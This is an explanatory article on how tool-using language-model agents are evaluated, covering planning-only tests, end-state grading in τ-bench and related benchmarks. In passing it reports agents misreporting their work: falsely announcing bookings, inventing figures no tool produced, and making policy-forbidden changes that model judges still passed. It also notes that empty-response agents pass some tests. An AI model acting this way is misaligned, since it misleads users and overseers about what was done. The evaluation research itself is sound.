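# Measuring planning, state persistence and error recovery separately in tool-using language-model agents

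## Why one success score cannot say what went wrong

A tool-using agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that can act, for example by querying a database, running a command, editing a file or booking a flight. Companies use such agents for customer service, programming and data analysis, where one job may take dozens of actions, most of which depend on earlier ones. Testers usually give the whole job a single score, pass or fail. A fail has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have chosen the wrong steps or put the right steps in the wrong order, it may have lost or misused a result it already had, or it may never have got past an error returned by a tool. These problems need different fixes, since better planning does not stop an agent from losing results. Researchers have therefore built tests, most of them in 2025 and 2026, that distinguish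 these failures.

### How a tool-using agent works

All such agents run a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one used by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either produces a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A step is one action together with its result, and a trajectory is the full record of steps in a run.

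The model's only input at each query is the prompt. At step 40, it can use information from step 3 only if that information is still in the conversation history or was saved to a file or database that it can read back. The model's context window limits the size of the history, and an agent can make hundreds of calls to answer a single request. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. The shorter version may omit a number computed early on.

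The harness is the software around the model. It runs the tool calls and keeps the history, and it may also retry failed calls or store results without the model's involvement. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A harness that resends failed requests on its own will therefore make its model look good at recovering from errors, so comparing two models on that ability requires running both in the same harness.

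Early research on tool use set much smaller tasks. According to *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), systems such as Toolformer and ReAct taught models to recognise a single need and format one correct request, and the main question was whether that one call was right. Knowing that a single call failed is almost enough to identify the error, because the model either picked the wrong tool or gave it the wrong arguments. Research then moved to long chains of calls, in which an agent has to preserve intermediate results, cope with failures and respect the dependencies between calls. Chen and colleagues found, across the literature they surveyed, that a single pass-or-fail signal grows less informative as tasks get longer.

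### One invented task, failed three ways

In a hypothetical task, an agent must find the days in one year when a river ran unusually high. It fetches daily river levels, in feet, from an API (a service that other programs can query), one month per request. It converts the levels to metres, computes the year's average as a baseline, and saves a cleaned file of all the readings. It then uses the file to flag every day when the river was more than one metre above the baseline. The API sometimes rejects a request because it is busy or because a date is in the wrong format.

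Planning is deciding which steps the job needs and in what order, given what each step depends on. Here the baseline depends on all twelve months, so the agent has to fetch every month's data before it computes the average.

State is what is true at a given step because of earlier steps. State persistence means correctly carrying a result from an earlier step into a later step that needs it. The baseline is a derived value, which means the agent computed it and cannot look it up or guess it later. The cleaned file, which is stored outside the conversation, is also state.

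Recovery is reaching the goal after something has failed, without harmful side effects such as writing the same data twice. The API's two failures call for different responses, because waiting and resending the request makes sense when the service is busy but doesn't help when the date format is wrong.

Planning, state persistence and error recovery all differ from single-step reasoning, which is choosing or computing one thing from what is already in view, such as converting 7.02 feet to 2.14 metres. An agent can do every conversion correctly and still average too early, because planning concerns the relations between steps. It can also go wrong when the number it needs is thirty steps back among hundreds of similar numbers. Conversely, an agent can get the multiplication wrong even when its plan, stored results and error handling are all in order. A test of any of those three abilities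 has to keep arithmetic errors out of the result, for instance by giving the agent a conversion tool.

Suppose the correct baseline is 2.14 metres. The threshold is then 3.14 metres, and two days exceed it: 14 January (3.90 metres) and 9 August (3.30 metres).

- In one run the agent fetches January and computes the baseline on the spot, before it has the other months. January was wet, so the baseline comes out at 2.60 and the threshold at 3.60. The agent flags 14 January only.
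- In another, the agent fetches everything, computes 2.14 correctly and saves the file. Several steps later, when it flags the days, it uses 2.41. The threshold becomes 3.41, and again the agent flags 14 January only.
- In a third, the API rejects the August request because of its date format. The agent resends the identical request twice, gives up and carries on with eleven months. The baseline hardly moves, but the August readings are missing, and the agent flags 14 January only.

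All three runs score zero and give the same answer, including the same date. A planning error caused the first failure, a lost value the second and a failed recovery the third. Checking the saved file would distinguish the third run, because its file is missing August, but the first two runs save the same correct file. An evaluator can tell those two apart only by checking the baseline at the point where the agent computed it.

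### End-state grading and what it misses

Checking the final contents of files or databases, and ignoring both the agent's account of its work and the exact path it took, is end-state grading. The best-known example is τ-bench, a set of test tasks that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built around customer service for a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has a policy document and tools that read and change a database. For each task the designers wrote down the correct database changes, and they worded the customer's instructions so that only one final database could be right. The score is a product,

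$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database matches the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In one task a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know the savings under two options. The agent passes if that return is the only change to the database and if the figures 54.04 and 41.64 appear somewhere in its messages. It may look things up in any order and phrase its replies as it likes.

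An agent can announce that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. A database comparison catches this easily, without human judgement and without penalising an unusual but valid sequence of actions. However, the score doesn't take into account how the agent reached the result. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that τ-bench supports extra checks on the agent's actions but doesn't count them towards the main reward in most tasks.

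In 2024, Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4o once on each of 115 shop tasks, and 40 runs failed. Every failed run scored zero whatever the cause, so they read the failures by hand to find out what went wrong. Four came from faulty task instructions. Of the other 36, about 55% involved a wrong argument or wrong information, 25% a wrong decision under the shop's rules, and 19% a request with several parts that the agent only partly completed. Even these categories leave the cause uncertain, because an agent can supply a wrong argument after misreading a list in front of it or after losing an identifier it retrieved ten steps earlier.

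Repeating the runs measures how reliable an agent is, but it does not identify why the agent fails either. The same paper introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. GPT-4o passed more than 60% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

Sierra, which made the original benchmark, released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026. *τ³-Bench* corrected errors in the older tasks and added a banking domain in which the agent must search 698 company documents, but it still grades agents on the final database. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update, leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the older tasks, while the best result on banking was 37.4%, by GPT-5.5.

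A pass can reveal as little about an agent's behavior as a fail. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the original τ-bench airline tasks, more than a GPT-4o agent did. In some tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found 11 instances in which the agent did a calculation in its own text instead of using the calculator tool as instructed. If the result is correct, the final state still matches and the score doesn't show how the agent got the value.

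The clearest demonstration comes from Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, who checked whether each tool call in a run was valid when the agent made it. On 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL v3, a benchmark of tool calling, they ran GPT-5.4 in two set-ups. One followed a plan that nobody had checked, and the other had a verifier check the plan first. Both succeeded on 94% of tasks. But every call was valid in only 47% of the runs with the unchecked plan, against 94% with the checked one. The identity behind this is simple:

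$$P(\text{success}) = q\,s + (1-q)\,r,$$

where *q* is the share of runs without an invalid call, *s* the success rate in those runs, and *r* the success rate in the runs that did contain one. With the unchecked plan *r* was 0.88, so about half of the successes came after an invalid call. With Llama-4 Maverick following unchecked plans, it was 138 successes out of 148. The checked set-up never succeeded after an invalid call, though with only 12 such runs that is thin evidence of an inability to recover. The split also leaves open why the first invalid call occurred. A skipped step and a stale identifier both lower *q*.

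If the final state holds too little information, another language model can judge the whole trajectory. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applies this method to τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with GPT-5 as the judge for most procedural checks. It concludes that between 27% and 78% of the runs scored as passes contained a breach of procedure, such as misstating the company's policy, though I would not rely on the exact percentages.

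Judges of this kind are consistent but not reliable. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) scored 2,160 τ²-bench runs and found that a model judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the end-state score on only 56.2% of runs. Human annotators examined 11 runs in which the agent had made a change the policy forbade, and the judge had passed at least ten of them. Im also lists failures that look alike in the final output, including accepting an incomplete intermediate result too early, as with the January baseline, and continuing without enough evidence, as with the missing August.

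### Holding two abilities fixed

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agent Planning Benchmark* that final success mixes the effects of plan quality, tool invocation, an unstable environment and recovery. A tester can separate much of this by varying the demand on one ability (planning, state persistence or error recovery) while supplying the other two or holding the demand on them constant. Only one cause of failure is then likely, so the tester doesn't have to guess the cause afterwards.

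A simplified model shows why this works. Suppose a job succeeds only if planning, state persistence and recovery all succeed, with independent probabilities *p*, *m* and *c*. The success rate is then *p* × *m* × *c*. A score of 0.72 fits *p* = 0.8, *m* = 0.9 and *c* = 1, and it fits *p* = 1, *m* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.9 just as well. If the tester hands over a correct plan and uses an API that never fails, *p* and *c* become 1 and the score is an estimate of *m*. For the river task, the three tests look like this:

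| Ability under test | What the tester supplies or holds fixed | What the tester varies |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An API that never fails; a harness that keeps every result in view under a clear name | The number of steps and the dependencies between them |
| State persistence | The full list of steps, in order; an API that never fails | The distance between computing the baseline and using it, and the number of similar figures in between |
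| Recovery | The full list of steps, in order; every earlier result in view | Whether, where and how the API refuses a request |

The last row relies on fault injection, which means making a chosen call fail on purpose, and on a clean run of the same task without the fault for comparison. An agent has a recovery problem if it flags the right days in the clean run but misses August after a rejected date. If it misses August in both runs, it has some other problem.

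The model's weak point is its assumption that planning, state persistence and error recovery are independent. A bad plan can give the agent more values to remember, and an agent stuck on an error fills its history with failed attempts, which pushes the baseline further back. Supplying a plan can also help the agent remember, because the written steps remind it which results it still has to use.

Sierra's banking tasks give a partial example of the method. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of them when it had to find the relevant documents itself and about 40% when Sierra supplied the exact documents. Searching therefore accounted for some of the failures, but most had another source. Sierra suggests that the model also had trouble understanding the documents, drawing the right conclusions and executing the actions, but the experiment removed only the need to search, so it doesn't measure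 how much each of these other problems contributed.

In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) took eighteen τ-bench shop tasks and varied how the agent reached its information and tools, while keeping the success check unchanged. In one version the agent held all the tools. In another it had to go through a single assistant who held them. In the hardest, six participants each held some of the tools and did not announce which. Hsu and Lu tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, in August 2026. At that sample size, neither of the two easier versions separated any pair of models, while the hardest separated five of the six pairs, in a comparison that Hsu and Lu call exploratory. The models did differ, but the easier versions put too little demand on the relevant ability to reveal it.

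Splitting the tools among six participants also changed how many recipients the agent could address, whether it had a map of their roles, and whether it got a referral when it asked the wrong participant. Hsu and Lu therefore treat these changes as a single intervention and don't attribute its effect to any one of them. The river task also risks mixing causes. If a tester injects three API faults and the agent's retries add twenty steps before it uses the baseline, a lower score may mean that the agent recovered poorly or that it lost the baseline value. To distinguish the two, the tester needs another condition with twenty harmless extra steps and no faults.

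## Testing the plan before anything is executed

An evaluator can test planning on its own by running no tools. The model receives a task and a list of tools and writes the steps it would take, and the evaluator scores the plan. Because no tool returns anything, the model has no results to keep track of and no errors to recover from.

### What makes a task need planning

A task needs multi-stage planning when later steps use the output of earlier ones, so that their order matters, and when no single call does the whole job. In the full river task, the agent needs all twelve months to compute the baseline, and it needs both the baseline and the cleaned file to flag the high days. The number of calls does not determine whether a task needs planning. For example, an agent that looks up the river level in twelve unrelated months can make its twelve calls in any order, because no call uses the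 result of another.

Researchers usually draw such a task as a directed acyclic graph. Each step is a point, an arrow runs from each step to every step that needs its output, and the arrows never form a loop. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, describe the shape of the graph with two numbers. Depth, *d*, is the number of steps in the longest chain of dependent steps. Breadth is the total number of steps divided by the depth:

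$$b = \frac{|V|}{d}.$$

Their example is the question of whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. One call looks up Google, two more find Instagram and then its parent company, and a fourth compares the results. The longest chain has three steps, so the depth *d* is 3 and the breadth *b* is 4/3. The river task has 16 steps: twelve requests for data and one call each to convert, average, save and flag. Its longest chain (fetch, convert, average, flag) has four steps, so its depth is 4 and its breadth is 4. Twelve unrelated lookups have a depth of 1 and a breadth of 12.

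The shape of a task's dependencies affects scores, though not always in the expected direction. In *PlanningArena*, Zheng, Cui and colleagues (2025) sorted tasks by their dependencies and tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. GPT-4o scored 44.4% on parallel tasks, where no step depends on another, and 40.0% on simple chains. On graph-shaped tasks, its scores ranged from 61.2% when several steps fed into one to 18.6% when several steps fed into several others. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 37.8% on parallel tasks to 13.3% on graphs overall.

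GPT-4o failed more than half of the parallel tasks. Wrong ordering cannot explain those failures because the steps in these tasks have no required order. A low score on a complex task may therefore come from errors in individual steps, which a tester has to check for separately.

### Posing each step alone

Evaluators can check whether a model can do the individual steps by posing each one as a separate task, with correct inputs, and comparing the results with the score on the whole task. For the river task, one question supplies a list of readings in feet and asks for metres. Another supplies all twelve months and asks for the average, and a third supplies the baseline and the cleaned file and asks for the high days. If the model answers every question correctly but fails the whole task, it can do the steps and has trouble choosing or connecting them. If it gets the average wrong even when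 given all the numbers, its failure on the whole task is weak evidence about planning.

In *OrchestrationBench* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a main model divides a user's request into subtasks and assigns each one to a specialised model, which makes the tool calls. The benchmark scores the division of work and the tool calls separately. Each test point assumes that all earlier steps succeeded, so an early mistake cannot lower a later score.

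On the English tasks, 15 of the 16 models scored between 0.46 and 0.85 for planning and between 0.75 and 0.89 for tool calls. The remaining model, EXAONE-4.0-32B, scored far lower on both. The two scores use different formulas, so the wider spread in planning doesn't prove that planning is the harder skill. Ahn and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the two scores across all 16 models, which would make the planning score nearly redundant. But without EXAONE-4.0-32B, the correlation calculated from the published scores drops to about 0.67. Models that call tools well also tend to plan well, but the correlation is too weak for either score to replace the other.

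These questions specify which step the model should do. A tester can also supply a correct history and have the model choose the next step. This is a smaller planning problem than writing the whole plan, and comparing the two shows how much a model depends on seeing results as it goes.

### Whole plans and next steps

TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark in which a model arranges a trip, already had a planning-only mode. It supplied the flight, hotel and restaurant information in advance, so the model only had to put together the itinerary. The score in this mode therefore didn't depend on how well the model searched, but the test covered only travel and always asked for a complete plan.

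The *Agent Planning Benchmark*, which Sun and colleagues released in June 2026, covers 22 categories of task, from spreadsheets to event planning. Its 4,209 cases fall into five settings:

| Setting | Cases | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 1,109 | Write every step before any tool runs |
| Next steps | 900 | Continue a partly completed run by one, two or three actions |
| Irrelevant tools | 1,500 | Do either of the above with 2 to 10 useless tools added to the list |
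| Broken tool | 300 | Choose the next action after a tool has failed |
| Unsolvable task | 400 | Recognise that no plan can work, and refuse |

For a whole plan, the model writes a short strategy and then an ordered list of tool calls, with a reason for each. It is told to assume that every tool works. When a call needs a value from an earlier step, the model describes the source, for example "the list of frames returned from Step 1". It therefore has to connect the steps correctly but doesn't have to hold or copy any values. The tasks take about 12 steps on average.

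In the next-steps setting, the model sees the request, the actions taken so far and what the tools returned, and it must write complete tool calls, including their arguments. When it has to predict two or three actions, it gets no tool results between them.

A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, judges each answer against a reference solution. It decides whether the answer is correct, grades it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and marks any of six types of error:

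- misunderstanding the goal;
- stopping too early or, in a whole plan, leaving out part of the task;
- breaking an explicit constraint;
- a logic error, such as a missing prerequisite or steps in an impossible order;
- misusing a tool;
- inventing a tool, a fact or a result.

One of GPT-5's failures illustrates the logic error. A customer wants to buy the toy cars in a picture for three nephews, plus however many extra cars it takes to give each nephew the same number. GPT-5's plan calculates the number of extra cars but then calculates the price from the original count. In a finished run, it would look as if the agent had computed the number and then lost it, but here nothing had been run, so the fault was in the plan.

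GPT-5 wrote a correct whole plan in 74.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 19.5%. Their scores on next steps were 77.4% and 57.6%, averaged over one, two and three actions. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of actions increased. GPT-5 dropped from 87.3% for the next single action to 67.3% for the next three, and GPT-4o dropped from 73.7% to 40.0%.

Over the task lengths tested, longer tasks reduced GPT-4o's planning accuracy far more than GPT-5's. GPT-4o got the whole plan right for 36.1% of tasks with up to five steps and 3.9% of tasks with more than twenty. GPT-5 scored 77.8% and 75.0% on the same groups.

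Even a pure planning score combines different kinds of error. GPT-5 broke an explicit constraint in 16.4% of its whole plans and made a logic error in 6.3%. For GPT-4o the rates were 43.7% and 36.4%, and it also left out part of the task in 33.5% of its plans (one plan can contain several errors). A plan that ignores a required file format is wrong, but it may still have every step in the right order. The rate of logic errors is therefore a better guide than the headline score to whether a model understands how the steps depend on each other.

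### The same tasks in both settings

The two headline scores come from different sets of tasks, so the difference between them could simply reflect easier material. Sun and colleagues therefore ran all 12 models on the same 300 underlying tasks in both settings, asking for only the next action in the step-by-step version. Five of the results were:

| Model | Whole plan correct | Next action correct | Difference (points) |
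|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 87.3% | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 86.3% | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.3% | 87.0% | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 15.7% | 68.7% | 53.0 |

Every model scored higher when choosing the next action than when writing the whole plan, by an average of 33.9 points (95% confidence interval 23.1 to 44.7). The top three models and GPT-4o were within 14 points of one another on the next action but more than 40 points apart on the whole plan, so a test of single steps would have missed most of the difference between them.

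However, the judge also marks next actions more strictly than whole plans. It must count any vague argument or potential problem in a next action as an error. For a whole plan, it decides whether the plan would solve the task, and it accepts arguments described in words. This leniency probably explains part of why 80% of GPT-5's whole plans passed. If GPT-5 had an independent 87.3% chance of getting each of twelve steps right, it would get all twelve right only about 20% of the time. The differences in the table therefore probably understate how much harder whole plans are.

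The next-step setting also tests some of the state tracking that whole plans avoid, because the model has to find the right values in the history. GPT-4o's accuracy on the next action fell from 77.0% near the start of a run to 67.7% near the end, and its rate of stopping too early rose from 0.7% to 8.0%. GPT-5 did best in the middle of a run, at 87.3%, and scored 81.7% near the end. GPT-4o may lose track of a long history or be bad at telling when a job is finished, and this experiment does not separate the two explanations.

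### Irrelevant tools, broken tools and impossible tasks

The irrelevant-tool setting adds tools that sound useful but cannot help, such as one that fetches a company's logo during an analysis of its share price. The share of whole plans GPT-5 got right fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, averaged over the different numbers of added tools, while its next-step score fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12.3 points on whole plans and 0.9 on next steps. A whole plan gives a model many more chances to pick a useless tool, so some difference between the two drops is expected.

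The scoring rule may exaggerate the drop. The judge has to fail any plan that uses an added tool, even if the extra call does no harm. In one case, GPT-5 planned to search a database for sightings of clownfish outside their native range. With an irrelevant tool on the list, its plan began with the same search but later looked up the fish's scientific classification, and its grade fell from 1 to 0. That step may be unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the plan would have missed the answer. These scores measure whether a model avoids useless tools, which matters for cost and speed, but they are a less reliable measure of whether it would have reached the goal.

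In the broken-tool setting, the model has just received an error from a tool, and the tool list now includes a substitute under a different name. GPT-5 switched to the substitute in 76.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 42.3%. GPT-5 chose some other tool that the judge considered a reasonable way forward in another 17.3% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in another 46.3%. The judge's instructions count both responses as correct, which narrows the gap to 93.6% for GPT-5 and 88.6% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a clearer problem and called the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases. The test ends after this single decision, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have reached the goal.

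Sun and colleagues made the unsolvable tasks by altering 100 ordinary ones in four ways. GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory constraints, 75% of those with an essential tool removed and 89% of those with a missing image. It refused only 40% of tasks with missing information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 19%. A typical task with missing information asks the agent to send a message to an email address that the user "mentioned during our phone call". The agent should refuse or ask for the address, but models often wrote a normal plan with a placeholder instead. Refusal rates need to be read alongside scores on solvable tasks, because a model that refused every task would score 100% on the unsolvable ones, much as an agent that did nothing could pass some of τ-bench's airline tasks.

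In a smaller test from the same benchmark, each tool had a price and the models had to find the cheapest plan that worked. All five models had already solved the tasks, but the test added cheap tools that combined several steps and overpriced tools that looked relevant. Gemini 3 Pro produced correct plans for 91.2% of the tasks and had the lowest average cost, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced correct plans for 82.5% and had the highest. Some of the drop from 100% may be due to chance, because a model that solved a task once may fail it on a second attempt.

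### How to score a plan

With no final database to check, the evaluator needs another way to tell a good plan from a bad one. One approach is to compare it with a reference plan by a fixed formula. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, did this in WorFBench, which has 2,146 test tasks. A program first pairs each step in the model's plan with the reference step closest to it in meaning, if the two are similar enough. It then finds the largest number of matched steps, *l*, that appear in an order the reference allows. The steps do not have to be next to each other. The score combines precision *p*, the share of the model's steps that fit, and recall *r*, the share of the reference steps that the plan covers:

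$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}, \qquad p = \frac{l}{|V^p|}, \qquad r = \frac{l}{|V^g|},$$

where |V^p| is the number of steps in the model's plan and |V^g| the number in the reference.

Suppose the reference plan for the river task has five steps: fetch the data, convert it to metres, compute the average, save the file and flag the high days. Saving and averaging can happen in either order, and WorFBench would accept both because it compares the model's plan with up to 20 valid orderings of the reference. A model might instead average the readings in feet, then convert both the readings and the average to metres. The baseline would still be 2.14 metres, since conversion multiplies every number by the same constant. But the reference requires conversion before averaging, so only four of the five steps match a valid ordering. Precision, recall and the score are therefore all 0.8.

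A plan that omits the step of saving the file scores higher, at 0.89. All four of its steps are correct, so its precision is 1, and it includes four of the five required steps, so its recall is 0.8. The formula therefore ranks a plan that never saves a required file above one that would have worked.

WorFBench also scores the graph by finding the largest group of steps whose arrows match the reference exactly. GPT-4 averaged 52.47% on this measure in 2024, about 15 points below its score for order alone. Qiao and colleagues conclude that models are worse at planning with graphs than with sequences. But some of the gap probably comes from the measure, because one wrong arrow can exclude a step that is in a workable position.

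*OrchestrationBench* uses a related method called graph edit distance. It counts the changes needed to turn the model's plan into the reference, scales the count to between 0 and 1, and subtracts it from 1. Ahn and colleagues left out tasks with more than one solution to avoid penalising valid alternatives, but this removes many realistic tasks. The scoring is also still partly arbitrary, because the reference groups steps into workflows according to the annotators' rules. For example, finding a celebrity's birthday and then their star sign belongs in one workflow, while a flight search and a hotel recommendation belong in two. A model could make the right calls in the right order and still lose points for grouping them differently.

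On this benchmark, GPT-4o scored 0.771 for planning in English and GPT-5 scored only 0.583, the reverse of their order in the *Agent Planning Benchmark*. Ahn and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, whereas Sun and colleagues used its default setting. The tasks and scoring also differ, so it is unclear which factor reversed the ranking. Given the reversal, a claim such as "GPT-5 plans better than GPT-4o" is incomplete without the test and settings used.

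The alternative to a formula is a judge that reads the plan and decides whether it would work. Sun and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts with human ones on 720 answers and found 92.2% agreement when the judge saw a reference solution and 80.8% when it did not. Seeing the reference could also bias the judge against other solutions, so they checked for that. The judge disagreed with the humans on about four of the 213 correct answers that followed the reference (1.9%) and about four of the 54 that took a different route (7.4%). There may be a small bias against solutions that differ from the reference, but 54 answers are too few to measure it precisely.

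The judge also accepted somewhat too many answers from weaker models. In this sample, humans accepted 86.7% of GPT-5's answers and 48.3% of GPT-4o's, while the judge accepted 85.0% and 55.0%. The gap between the two models may therefore be larger than the difference in their benchmark scores.

*OrchBench* (2026) tests plans for teams of agents by running them in a simulation, and also uses a model to judge whether a plan divides the work sensibly. For large plans, the full graph would be too long, so the judge receives summary statistics and a sample of the steps. It could easily miss a mistaken dependency outside that sample.

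### Whether better plans lead to better runs

A planning score is useful for diagnosing agents only if a plan's quality affects the outcome when an agent carries it out. Sun and colleagues tested this on 200 tasks from τ²-bench and 200 from ToolSandbox, another benchmark in which agents use working tools. Three models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each wrote a plan and carried it out, then received a critique of that plan, revised it once and carried out the new version. Everything else stayed the same, so any consistent improvement should come from the revision.

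All three models improved on both benchmarks. Their ToolSandbox scores, which measure how closely a run matches the expected course, rose by 3.4 to 5.5 points. Their average τ²-bench rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.03 to 0.07. Better plans can therefore produce better runs, at least for these models.

The plans improved far more than the rewards. On the τ²-bench tasks, the share of correct plans rose by 30.5 points for GPT-4o, 30 for Qwen3-VL-235B and 40.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while their rewards rose by 0.07, 0.03 and 0.07. If every newly corrected plan had turned a failed run into a successful one, the rewards would have risen by 0.30 or more. In many runs, the agent must have succeeded despite a flawed first plan or failed despite a sound revised one.

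Gemini 3 Pro wrote the critique after seeing the reference actions or success criteria, which an agent at work would not have. It was instructed not to reveal them, but saying that a plan has a logic error and explaining the cause still helps the planning model find the fault. Gemini 3 Pro also scored the revised plans. The experiment shows that fixing a plan's faults helps, but not that an agent's unaided plan predicts its success.

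Merely writing a plan had mixed effects. Compared with acting directly, planning first raised Qwen3-VL-235B's τ²-bench reward from 0.47 to 0.58 but lowered its ToolSandbox score from 80.7 to 79.1. In a separate experiment without execution, reviewing its own work using the six error types raised the same model's score on whole plans from 29.3% to 58.0% but lowered its score on next steps from 78.0% to 74.0%. Sun and colleagues attribute such losses to over-correction. In one example, a model correctly chose to convert written predictions such as "5-15 years" into numbers before calculating with them. After reviewing that choice, it decided to skip the conversion to save time and then used figures that no tool had produced.

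### Agents that replan at every step

Most agents choose each action only after reading the result of the previous one, so a mistake in an initial plan may never affect what they do. If so, a test of written plans measures an ability that agents don't need in practice.

In May 2026, Otani and colleagues published a comparison of the two approaches on about 3,000 questions that required looking things up in databases or Wikipedia. The agent either chose one action at a time or wrote a complete plan, carried it out, and planned again only if a call failed. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They found no statistical evidence that working step by step was more accurate, whatever the depth or breadth of the task, and writing a complete plan used only a third to a half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). For questions like these, a model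 can evidently plan most of its actions in advance.

The result only partly answers the objection. The planning agents could try again after a failure, whereas the *Agent Planning Benchmark* scores only the first plan. The tasks were also well defined, with the necessary steps largely clear from the question. Otani and colleagues accept that working step by step may still be better for exploratory tasks, where the agent must learn something before it can decide what to do. Qiao and colleagues met the same problem in WorFBench when they included tasks set in simulated households and online shops. The right actions depended on what the agent found there, so the reference plans could only describe broad stages.

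The matched comparison on 300 tasks gives the objection partial support. Models that wrote better whole plans also chose better next actions, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. But the 12 models ranged from small open ones to the leading systems of late 2025, and almost any two tests would rank such a varied group in a similar order. The scores themselves were far apart. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, got 15.7% of whole plans right but 68.7% of next actions. The whole-plan score is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent that replans constantly will choose well, and it underestimates weaker models most.

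The next-action score also doesn't measure how an agent performs in a real run, because the test always supplies a correct history, while a real agent has to continue from its own mistakes. A direct test would save the agent's initial plan, let the agent replan freely as it works, and check task by task whether flawed plans precede failed runs. On the river task, this would show whether an agent that planned to average too early detected in time that eleven months were missing.

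## Supplying the plan and measuring execution alone

Tests of written plans leave out the tools and their results. The reverse test gives the model the correct plan and every fact it needs, then measures how well it carries out the plan. If the model follows the plan it received, any remaining failure is not a planning failure.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use "execution" to mean the ability to carry out a plan. They built their test in response to researchers who had found that models fail once a puzzle gets long enough, and had concluded that the models cannot really reason. But the models had followed the correct procedure for many steps before going wrong, so Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models knew the plan but failed to execute it. Execution includes both doing each step correctly and carrying its result into the next one,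 so a low score alone is not evidence of poor state persistence.

### A running sum with nothing to plan

The model must keep a running total. It first receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn it receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers, adds them to the total and reports the result. The words are the plan, because they specify what to look up and in what order, and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge needed. The model has no tools, so it does the lookups and additions itself.

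The tester sets the number of turns and the number of words per turn, which multiply to give the number of steps. Fifty turns of two words and a hundred turns of one word both take 100 steps, but they are not equally hard. With the total held constant, Qwen3-32B did worse when the work was spread over many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn. A claim about how many steps a model can manage therefore needs to include the number of steps per turn.

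Sinha and colleagues measure step accuracy and task accuracy. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the update at a given step is right, starting from whatever total the model reported before. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to and including that step. Suppose the words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), so the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. If a model reports 88, 75 and 11, its only mistake is at the second step. The third update counts as correct for step accuracy because 75 − 64 = 11, but the run counts as failed for task accuracy from the second step onwards. Similarly, an agent on the river task that starts from a wrong baseline of 2.41 metres and sets the threshold at 3.41 has done that step correctly, even though the threshold is wrong.

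### How small error rates compound

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *t* steps with probability

$$P(\text{no mistake in } t \text{ steps}) = p^t.$$

The horizon *H* is the number of steps at which this probability drops to a chosen success rate *s*. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p},$$

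rounded up to a whole step. For *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, this is −0.6931 / −0.01005 ≈ 68.97, so the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at step 69. For *p* = 0.995 it falls below one half at step 139.

| Step accuracy | Success falls below 50% at step | Success falls below 80% at step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 3 |
| 95% | 14 | 5 |
| 99% | 69 | 23 |
| 99.5% | 139 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 224 |

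Raising per-step accuracy *p* from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon, while raising it from 90% to 90.5% leaves the horizon at about 7 steps. When *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can finish. The illusion in the paper's title is that an improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a test of short tasks.

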